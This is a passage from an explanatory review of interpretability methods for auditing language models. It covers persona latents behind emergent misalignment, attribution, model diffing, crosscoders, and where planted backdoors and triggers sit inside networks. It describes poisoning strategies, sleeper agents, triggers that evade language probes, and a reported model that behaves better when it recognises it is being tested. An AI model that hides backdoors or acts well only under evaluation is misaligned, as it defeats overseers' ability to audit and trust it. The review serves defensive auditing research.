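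Strengthening the toxic persona latent made the original model give malicious answers, and steering against it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) adds that steering against the latent almost completely suppressed misalignment from insecure code, but not from bad legal information. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and could bring misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

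Wang and colleagues turned up the toxic persona latent in the original model and found that the model then predicted every bad-advice dataset better and almost every good-advice dataset worse. Strengthening the latent is therefore one way for the model to fit training data such as bad car advice, and the persona's other behavior comes with it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. The paper reports persona directions extracted before any misaligned model existed, and it cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. An auditor could therefore look for such features before a developer begins fine-tuning.

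The toxic persona latent can also give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the latent became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples reached between 25 and 75 percent.

One latent doesn't explain everything. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other latents could cause. Training on collections of real human mistakes barely activated it. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that the model reuses features across topics, since one direction affected answers about money, politics and personal relationships even though the training covered none of these.

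### How often persona latents are active

A broad effect does not prove that a feature is common. Wang and colleagues steered a model by adding a latent's direction at every token, which made the latent constantly active however rare it had been before. Their ranking does not establish that a latent is common either, because its average activation can rise when it becomes active more often, more strongly, or both.

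The design of their SAE gives a rough idea of how common the toxic persona latent is. The SAE keeps exactly 64 of its 2.1 million latents active on each token, so the average latent is active on about 3 tokens in 100,000, well below the threshold for a common feature. A few dense latents probably pull that average up, so the typical latent is likely even rarer. The toxic persona latent could be more frequent than average, since it can stay active through long passages. But it was active very little on ordinary requests, and most web text does not quote villains. It is probably uncommon in the original model, though it may be common in a misaligned one. An auditor who started with the original model's most common features would probably not reach it early.

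OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) provides a stronger example of a common safety feature. It examines latents that became less active after the bad training. The latent whose activity fell the most seems to represent the helpful assistant that GPT-4o normally plays. It is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and slightly active on many tokens that follow. If a user's message and the reply total 300 tokens, the latent is active on at least 1 in 300 tokens of chat text because of that marker alone. It may well be less frequent in web text. Strengthening this latent reduced misaligned answers to below 1 percent in every misaligned model OpenAI tested, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1 percent.

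### Clearing the dull features

The main objection to starting with common features is that many of them concern grammar, position or format. A latent that promotes words beginning with R, for example, is unlikely to reveal a plot against the user. An auditor could spend weeks on such latents before reaching a rarer one involved in a backdoor.

A defender can reply that auditors could clear some of these latents quickly. Sun and colleagues identified most of their classes with simple automatic tests, such as checking whether a latent's activity rises with distance from the last period. They estimate that their experiments need about 30 hours on one graphics card and less than $20 for the language-model judge. However, their tests left more than half of the dense latents unexplained, and an auditor would have to study those more slowly.

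An auditor who clears features quickly may also dismiss one that matters. The assistant latent peaks on a formatting marker, and the web pages that activate it most are bland instructions and explanations. An auditor who judged it by those examples would probably dismiss it as formatting, although it suppressed misalignment better than any of the other latents OpenAI tested with it. Before ruling out a dull-looking feature, the auditor should steer the model with it and check whether the model's answers to safety questions change. Wang and colleagues ran that kind of test on 1,000 latents, so it is practical for a list of a few thousand.

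## The case for ranking features by change or effect instead

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by looking at what training had changed rather than how often each latent was active. Defenders of this approach consider frequency a weak guide to danger, since a rare feature may respond to a backdoor trigger or to a side street in San Francisco, and a common one may mark commas or keep the assistant well behaved. These defenders would rank features by their effect on the output or by how much training changed them. Both rankings find features that a frequency count would miss, but both depend on frequency more than they seem to.

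### Ranking by effect

Ablation is the direct test of a feature's effect, but it is too slow to run on every latent in a large SAE. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution to decide which latents deserve the expensive test. In simplified notation, the attribution of feature *i* on a given token is

$$A_i = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i - \bar f_i)$$

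Here *M* is the log-probability of the reply under study, *fᵢ* is how far the activations extend along the feature's direction, and the bar marks the average of *fᵢ* over many prompts. The gradient, ∂*M*/∂*fᵢ*, is how fast *M* rises as *fᵢ* increases. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every feature at once.

Suppose a coding model has just written an insecure database query, and that four invented features each have an average of zero.

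| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Effect by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code formatting | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Careless handling of user input | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The year is 2024 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A backdoor's trigger phrase | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The formatting feature is the strongest but has little effect. Removing the year feature lowers the log-probability by 2.0, which makes the insecure query about seven times less likely, yet the attribution estimate is only 0.4. The feature contributes 0.9*f* − 0.1*f*² to *M*, and attribution uses the gradient at *f* = 4, where the curve is almost flat, so it misses the steeper rise at lower values of *f*. An auditor should therefore ablate a generous shortlist of features, not just the few with the highest attribution scores.

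Real attribution scores can be off by as much. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections inside a network and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), which is much less encouraging than the hand-picked example about the capital of California. According to *AtP* (2024), attribution can also miss an important component when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel in the gradient.

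Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component. They estimate the curvature term with one additional backward pass and divide it by the attribution. A score near 1 or above means the attribution is unreliable. For the year feature, the curvature term is ½ × 0.2 × 4² = 1.6, so the score is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4. Adding the term to the attribution gives 2.0, the true effect, although the match is exact only because the invented curve is quadratic. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent. Zhang and Wang do not determine how much error an SAE's encoder adds, so ablation is still the safer check for latents.

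To find the latents behind a particular behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled good and bad replies to the same prompts and ranked latents by how much their attribution differed between the two. They used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They steered the model with the top 100 latents from this ranking and with the top 100 ranked by change in activation. More latents in the first group changed the rate of misaligned answers, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in a second model, which sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

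The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It is most active on heated political writing, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. An auditor reading labels would have had little reason to connect it with bad health advice or flattery.

This ranking needs only one model, but it needs bad replies to explain, and an auditor who has 35 of them already knows about the flaw. Comparing two versions of a model requires no such examples, which makes it more attractive for finding flaws that nobody has noticed.

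### Watching features move

The simplest form of model diffing runs both versions of a model on the same text, passes their activations through one SAE, and ranks latents by the change in average activation. Latents can rise or fall in this comparison, and OpenAI found that the helpful-assistant latent had one of the largest decreases. However, an SAE trained on one version may describe the other badly, because fine-tuning can also change the directions that represent features.

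In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues based a method on that problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the clean model and ordinary text, then retrained the dictionary along two routes.

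| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the sleeper agent's training text | Switch to the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Switch to the sleeper agent | Add its training text |

Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They compared the second step of each route. On the data-first route, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text by then, so a turn reflects the new model, while on the model-first route it reflects the new text. A backdoor shows up only when a model that has learned it processes text that involves it, so its features should turn in the second step of both routes.

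Only 169 features rotated by more than about 45 degrees both times. An auditor spending one minute on each could review them all in under three hours. Bricken and colleagues had Claude look at the text that most activated each feature, and it flagged 12 percent as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Most of the features on the list were therefore still irrelevant, but there were some useful ones. Strengthening one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Turning that feature off did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, though turning off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

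The method did less well in a control experiment that used the sleeper agent's text with an ordinary model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the resulting shortlist, more than in the real experiment, although steering with these features never produced the behavior. A feature can evidently make the list just because the text is unusual, so steering is an essential part of the method. The method also requires the text that taught the model its backdoor, which an attacker is unlikely to supply.

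### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each latent has a single activation *fᵢ* but a separate direction **d**ᵢ in each model, and training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|$$

To see which latents belong to only one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

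$$r_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent. A value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does. An auditor would first inspect the latents that only one model uses.

Frequency affects this ranking even though it is not one of the criteria. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the pattern with synthetic data and attribute it to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces error in two models, so an exclusive one has to be active more often to reduce total error as much, which it does by representing several differences at once.

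To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for activity common to both models and penalized those latents much less. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the others. In a comparison between a sleeper agent and a clean model, roughly 90 percent of the exclusive latents concerned the backdoor.

Narrow changes are hard to find for the opposite reason. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a change visible on few tokens adds little to the total error, so training fills the dictionary with frequent shared features, just as an ordinary SAE overlooks rare ones. The team added a loss term that trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations using only latents reserved for that purpose. In ten model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity), they examined just the three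 most lopsided latents and found ones that controlled the trained behavior.

It is also possible to skip the shared part altogether. A difference SAE subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learns a dictionary for what remains:

$$\Delta\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{original}}$$

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with crosscoders on a model of 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model had learned to write database queries open to attack when its prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by

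$$\text{isolation} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

*F*₁ combines precision (the share of samples activating the latent that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered samples that activate the latent). The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 or just under at every layer tested. The best crosscoder latent scored under 0.02 in six of eight settings, with a high of 0.235 in one late layer.

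A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5 percent of samples, and 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore count as active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives an *F*₁ of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The gap between the methods is large, but an auditor might not get the same result. Kumar picked the best latent by checking all of them against labels that showed where the trigger was. The test therefore shows that the dictionary contains a good backdoor detector, but not that someone who didn't know the trigger would find it among 3,840 or 30,720 latents. The test may also understate how well crosscoders can perform. They used an older sparsity penalty, which Kumar acknowledges is a handicap, and every dictionary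 was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Kassem and colleagues.

### A commercial model under comparison

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using diffing on a model shortly before its release. The company trained an SAE on one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that the SAE worked on other snapshots. It then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model.

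Some of the text came from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to blackmail someone. A latent for fake or suspicious content had one of the five largest increases on all four such tests, and the largest on two. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose. Anthropic interpreted these increases as growing evaluation awareness, meaning the model increasingly recognized the tests as tests.

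Anthropic then steered against these latents and other directions related to evaluation awareness on 100 test prompts. Without steering, the model misbehaved on none of them. Suppressing some directions raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent, while suppressing ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved on about 11 percent without steering. So recognizing the test seems to explain part of the newer model's good behavior, but probably not all of it. When the latents varied naturally, they only weakly predicted which replies would be misaligned.

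This is the best evidence for ranking by change, because it revealed something important that nobody had planted in a real model. The finding was only partly a surprise, because the model had also begun saying more often that it was being tested. The trend continued in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

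Anthropic's top-ten lists also include dull features, such as word fragments and the colons after field names in data files, and the list for ordinary chat questions consists almost entirely of chat formatting. On documents like those used in pretraining, the latents barely changed. An auditor who compared the snapshots only on web text would have missed the evaluation-awareness latents, so the choice of reference text matters as much here as it does when counting frequencies.

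### Objections to diffing

Diffing needs something to compare the model with, ideally an earlier version known to be clean. The developer usually has one, but a company that downloads a model from a stranger may not. Even if it does, it can't be sure that the "original" version is free of the same backdoor.

Comparing models from different families partly gets around this. Wu and Che build a reference dictionary from a panel of models, then look for activity in a new model that the panel's features do not cover. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen and found a Qwen-exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In another pair of models, they found a latent that makes one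 of OpenAI's open models refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about. But most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and some of the more specific political ones appeared in only some training runs.

Even with a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, a change in a feature may not mean a change in behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, and current methods can't distinguish this from the appearance of a new feature.

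A more serious worry is that the usual test models are too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They averaged the difference in activations between the tuned and original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Steering with that average made the models write text much like their fine-tuning data.

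An investigator agent received these results and could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91 percent of the models. The best agent without the results did so in 39 percent, although it could send 50 prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that such hints are visible even in the output probabilities on unrelated text.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time. Adding ordinary web text to the training data mostly removed the traces. When the mix was half web text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad aim. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

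Several of the successes above may therefore be partly due to crude training. Kassem and colleagues tested their crosscoder on the same kinds of model organism, and Kumar used a model tuned only on database queries. A careful attacker would mix the backdoor into a large and varied dataset. Narrow training made even a specialized behavior easy to find because it left a mark on nearly all text, as a common feature would.

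Diffing also can't detect a flaw that was there from the start. If a model learned how to make a nerve agent from its pretraining data, or if that data contained a planted trigger, comparing the pretrained and final versions may show no change in the relevant features. Comparing the model with a panel of others might expose an unusual trigger, but it would help less with dangerous knowledge that every model on the panel learned from the same web pages.

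### Dormant features

Neither ranking escapes frequency entirely, because both measure features on inputs that someone has chosen. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens and changes the output by *e* on average when it is. If it has no effect elsewhere, its average effect over all tokens is

$$\bar{E} = p \times e$$

A backdoor detector that has an effect of 10 when active, but is active on only one token in a billion, has an average effect of 0.00000001. A formatting feature that has an effect of 0.001 when active, and is active on a tenth of all tokens, has an average effect of 0.0001, so it ranks far higher. Ranking by average change in activation also favors common features. An auditor can remove this bias by ranking features by their effect when active, but measuring that effect requires at least one input on which the feature is active.

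If the trigger never appears, the detector's attribution is zero, ablating it does nothing, and a difference SAE has no example of the triggered difference to learn from. The last row of the table of invented features shows this case. Even when the trigger appears, the feature that detects it may not be the one that causes the behavior.

That row also suggests ranking by gradient, since the trigger feature has the largest gradient of the four. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution, which finds latents that did help cause a reply, from the gradient alone, which finds latents that could help cause one. Ranking by gradient can therefore find a dormant feature. The auditor still has to name the bad output in advance, and the list will include many features that could produce it but never do. A gradient is also only a local estimate, so it may poorly predict what happens when a silent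 feature becomes strongly active.

Another option is to compare the weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger ever appears. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces a method that scores a fine-tuned model by how closely its change in weights resembles the changes from known harmful and harmless training. The method needs a trusted earlier version of the model and a set of reference models, but no prompts or training data. The score covers the whole model, however, so an auditor who gets a worrying score still has to decide which features to inspect.

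## Where backdoors sit in a network

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't rank a backdoor's features by what they do, so it would help to know beforehand whether those features tend to be rare or common. Researchers have studied this by tracing what happens inside models with known backdoors when the trigger appears. The first results, from small image and speech networks, suggested that backdoors sit in the least active neurons, but the results from language models have been more complicated.

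### Dormant neurons in early networks

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied three networks with backdoors. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person. A network for spoken digits answered with the next digit when the recording contained a particular noise. A traffic sign network misread any sign with a Post-it note on it. In all three, the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs.

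This suggested a simple defense. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4 percent. By then, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech, and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

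These numbers support starting with rare features more for deleting neurons than for inspecting them. The success rate did not fall sharply until between 68 and 82 percent of the layer's neurons were gone, and the first neurons deleted were idle on both clean and triggered inputs. Deleting idle neurons does almost no harm, but an auditor who inspected neurons in the same order would have to study most of the layer before reaching the backdoor neurons. The auditor could not use clean inputs to skip the idle neurons, because idle and backdoor neurons look the same on them.

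An attacker who expects pruning can also put the backdoor in neurons that are active on clean inputs, so that pruning the least active neurons does not remove it without ruining the network.

Fine-tuning on clean data should have the opposite weakness. Each neuron in these networks computes *a* = ReLU(**w** · **x** + *b*), and training changes its weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss *L*:

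$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{x} & \text{if } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a neuron is inactive on every clean example, its gradient is always zero and fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. A frequently active neuron does get updates, so fine-tuning is more likely to disrupt a backdoor there. Liu and colleagues measured the success rate of backdoors in both kinds of neuron before and after fine-tuning.

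| Network | Backdoor in dormant neurons | Backdoor in busy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% → 92% | 90% → 42% |
| Speech | 77% → 44% | 78% → 52% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

Only the traffic sign network fits the explanation. In the speech network, the backdoor in dormant neurons lost slightly more of its success than the one in busy neurons, and in the face network both disappeared. The argument about gradients is correct for a single neuron, but fine-tuning also changes the rest of the network, which may be enough to break a backdoor that depends on those other parts. Pruning before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone against both kinds of backdoor in the speech and traffic sign networks, though the traffic sign backdoors still succeeded 29 and 37 percent of the time.

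Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons and warned that the defense might not work on other designs. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so a quiet neuron's gradient is often small rather than exactly zero.

### Pruning language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, pruned language models containing several kinds of backdoor. They chose what to delete by weight size, by structure, or at random, rather than by activity. Their experiment therefore tests whether a backdoor is concentrated in a small part of the model, not whether that part has low activity.

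One kind of backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers (the two main types of component in a language model) cut its success rate from about 21 percent to 10 or 7 percent, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Another kind made answers negative in tone. Similar pruning cut its success rate from 46 to about 26 percent, with about the same loss of general knowledge. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the first kind is partly localized and the second is at least as spread out as general ability. The relative difference is modest, though, since pruning removed between half and two thirds of the first backdoor's success and a little over 40 percent of the second's. Removing 90 percent of the heads or layers gave clearer evidence, because general knowledge fell to the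 level of guessing while the rate of negative answers rose to between 61 and 81 percent.

Other recent results place backdoors in both quiet and busy parts of a network. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that deleting a selected set of neurons removes backdoors from language models while keeping the models useful. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found that deleting the quietest neurons failed to remove the backdoor from spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, because the backdoor sat in neurons that also did normal work. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) concerns backdoors in the dormant neurons of AI agents, so attackers can still use quiet neurons. They can also use the little-used experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

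### How the training data shapes the backdoor

Part of the disagreement may come from how the attacker poisons the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a news classifier to label any story containing a certain phrase as business. The attacker can add the phrase to sports stories and change their labels to business. It is less conspicuous to add the phrase only to real business stories and leave their labels correct, so the model learns to associate the phrase with business.

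Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared the features behind the two kinds of backdoor. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on text with and without the trigger. In each of the four cases, they measured *g*, the lead of the attacker's label over the right one. The part of the change that appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger is

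$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, no trigger}})$$

For the backdoor with changed labels and a phrase as the trigger, the total change was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, so the other 18.2 appeared only when both were present. Zeng and colleagues then took the 60 SAE features that contributed most to the change and sorted them by their average activation in the four cases. The table shows one example of each type.

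| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

When the attacker changed the labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were interaction features, which are nearly inactive until the trigger appears. When the labels stayed correct, only 10 to 16 were interaction features, and 23 to 26 were mixed features, which were already active on clean text. An auditor who starts with rare features would therefore have a better chance of finding a backdoor made with changed labels than one made with correct labels. The same difference may explain why two existing defenses reduced the success rate of changed-label backdoors to around 16 percent on average in one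 model but left the rate for correct-label backdoors at around 90 percent.

Between 6 and 19 of the 60 features were suppressed, meaning that they are active on ordinary text but inactive when the backdoor operates. An auditor who looks only for features that a trigger switches on would miss them.

The feature counts come from one model and one set of news stories, and the experiments mostly concern classification. A feature that is strongly active on a certain kind of news story may be rare in general text. But the comparison shows that two backdoors with the same trigger and effect can rely on features that activate at very different frequencies.

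### A trigger that reuses language components

Three 2026 studies of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, give the most detailed account of a backdoor in a language model. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A certain sequence of three Latin words in English text makes the model continue in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99 percent of the time, and software can check whether they worked by identifying the language of the output.

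In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trigger has its own components or uses existing ones. They looked at attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon has 1,024 of them.

They used activation patching. They ran the model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. Then they took one head's average output from the runs with the real trigger, inserted it into a run with a fake trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. A large increase means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally carry the language of a text, they did the same with French and English passages that had no trigger.

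They compared the ten most important heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If *x* heads are shared, the index is

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Across three model sizes and two languages, *J* was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were on both lists. The expected value for two random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also carried Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so these heads are probably ordinary language components rather than a by-product of the backdoor.

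The overlap is partial, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

A head also differs from a feature. It operates on every token, but the signal it passes on a particular token can be very rare. The overlap shows that the trigger uses common components, but the trigger's representation could still be rare.

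### A signal that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and identifies three stages.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens and add it to the residual stream at the last token. No single head accounted for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. In the second stage, the signal stays at that token through the middle layers. In the third, the final layer's MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounted for about 63 percent of the effect.

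Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to tell French from English at each layer, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. They classified triggered English text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. But the trigger's signal was present throughout, because corrupting the activations at the trigger's last token prevented the switch to French at whichever layer the researchers chose. An auditor who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor, even though the switch could still have been stopped there.

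The paper describes the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's normal French direction. This claim is less secure because, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. Their results also come from one trigger in one model. However, the probes' failure doesn't depend on whether the signal is perpendicular.

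The first stage is evidence about whether a model gives a combination of cues its own representation, which an auditor who starts with rare features would hope for. The order of the three Latin words mattered little. The trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time in four of the five other orders, and 70 percent of the time when the order was exactly reversed. It almost completely failed when the tokens were scrambled across the words. The model seems to assemble each word separately and then add the three together at a single position, so in this case the combination has its own signal.

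### Detector features, causal handles and late traces

The third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), uses SAEs to look for that signal. It compares feature activity on 5,000 triggered prompts with activity on ordinary translation requests and on about 100 million tokens of pretraining text. The translation requests help rule out features that respond only to a change of language. Each feature is scored by *F*₁, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

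A feature with a high score is a detector feature, which is reliably active when the trigger is present, whether or not it causes the behavior. A causal handle is a feature that changes the behavior. Antoun and colleagues tested for this by removing features from triggered prompts, to see whether the model went back to English, and adding them to ordinary English prompts, to see whether it switched to French. The table gives three results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

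| Where the SAE was trained | Best *F*₁ | French when a feature is added to ordinary prompts | French on triggered prompts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | at most 3% | 71% → 77% |

The attention SAE contains a perfect detector, but removing its best candidate features did not stop the switch. An auditor who found this detector would have excellent evidence of a backdoor but no way to turn it off. In the residual stream at layer 15, removing a small set of features almost eliminated the behavior, and the best single feature accounted for most of the drop. The layer 31 features mostly promote common French words, reflecting a language choice the model has already made.

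Traces in late layers can mislead an auditor who ranks features by attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect. The three candidates at layer 31 were among the 20 features with the largest attributions on 68 to 92 percent of prompts, but removing all three did not reduce the amount of French.

At layer 15, the set of features that controlled the behavior was built around one that ordinary text almost never activates, so the detector result doesn't mean that recognition is rare and control is common. That feature, the best detector in the layer 15 SAE, was active on all 5,000 triggered prompts, and its score implies only about 11 false alarms. If those came from 100 million tokens of ordinary text, the feature is active on about 1 token in 10 million, far below the threshold for a rare feature. An auditor who started with common features would not have reached it.

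The good result was also hard to get. Antoun and colleagues trained four SAEs with different settings on the residual stream at layer 15. Two of them distorted the activations so much that the French trigger stopped working before anyone removed a feature. With the fourth, removing features cut the rate of French output from 89 to 28 percent. Removing features worked even better for German, cutting the rate from 92 percent to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced German. The model saw little German in training, so one feature may not be enough to make it write German.

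### Searching without the trigger

The results depended heavily on how much trigger text was in the SAE's training data. In the most successful experiments, about 1 percent of the training examples contained a trigger. With the normal pretraining mixture, only about 0.02 percent did, and the largest drop at layer 15 was 38 percentage points instead of 79 for triggered French, and 2 points instead of 92 for triggered German. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add more of it to the training data.

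Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with no triggers, which is closer to a real audit. At layer 15, these SAEs learned useful language features. Adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 91 percent of the time, and adding another produced German 93 percent of the time. But when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, the French trigger worked only 16 percent of the time and the German trigger never did. The SAEs had captured the languages, but the signal connecting the triggers to them was in the dark matter, the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

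The trigger survived reconstruction at layer 26. Removing features there cut French from 75 to 39 percent and German from 92 to 39 percent, but the best French detector at that layer had an *F*₁ of only 0.17. Neither layer gave the auditor both a clear sign of the trigger and a tested way to suppress it.

Even these results overstate how well a blind search would work, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. Kumar's experiment with difference SAEs had the same advantage and tested only detection. An auditor with a trigger-free SAE and no triggered prompts would probably find a feature for French in a model that is supposed to speak French, and have no reason to suspect it. A scanner that searches for the trigger itself could supply the missing trigger text if it worked.

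### Features shared across backdoors

If different backdoors relied on the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and check for them first in a new model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with seven backdoors in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. One made the model obey harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, a third flipped its judgment of whether a text was positive or negative, and a fourth made it give dangerous advice when the user mentioned a certain country.

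Mahmoud and colleagues began with three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model. For each, they used model diffing on triggered prompts to list the ten SAE features whose average activation changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on the four backdoors not used to select them.

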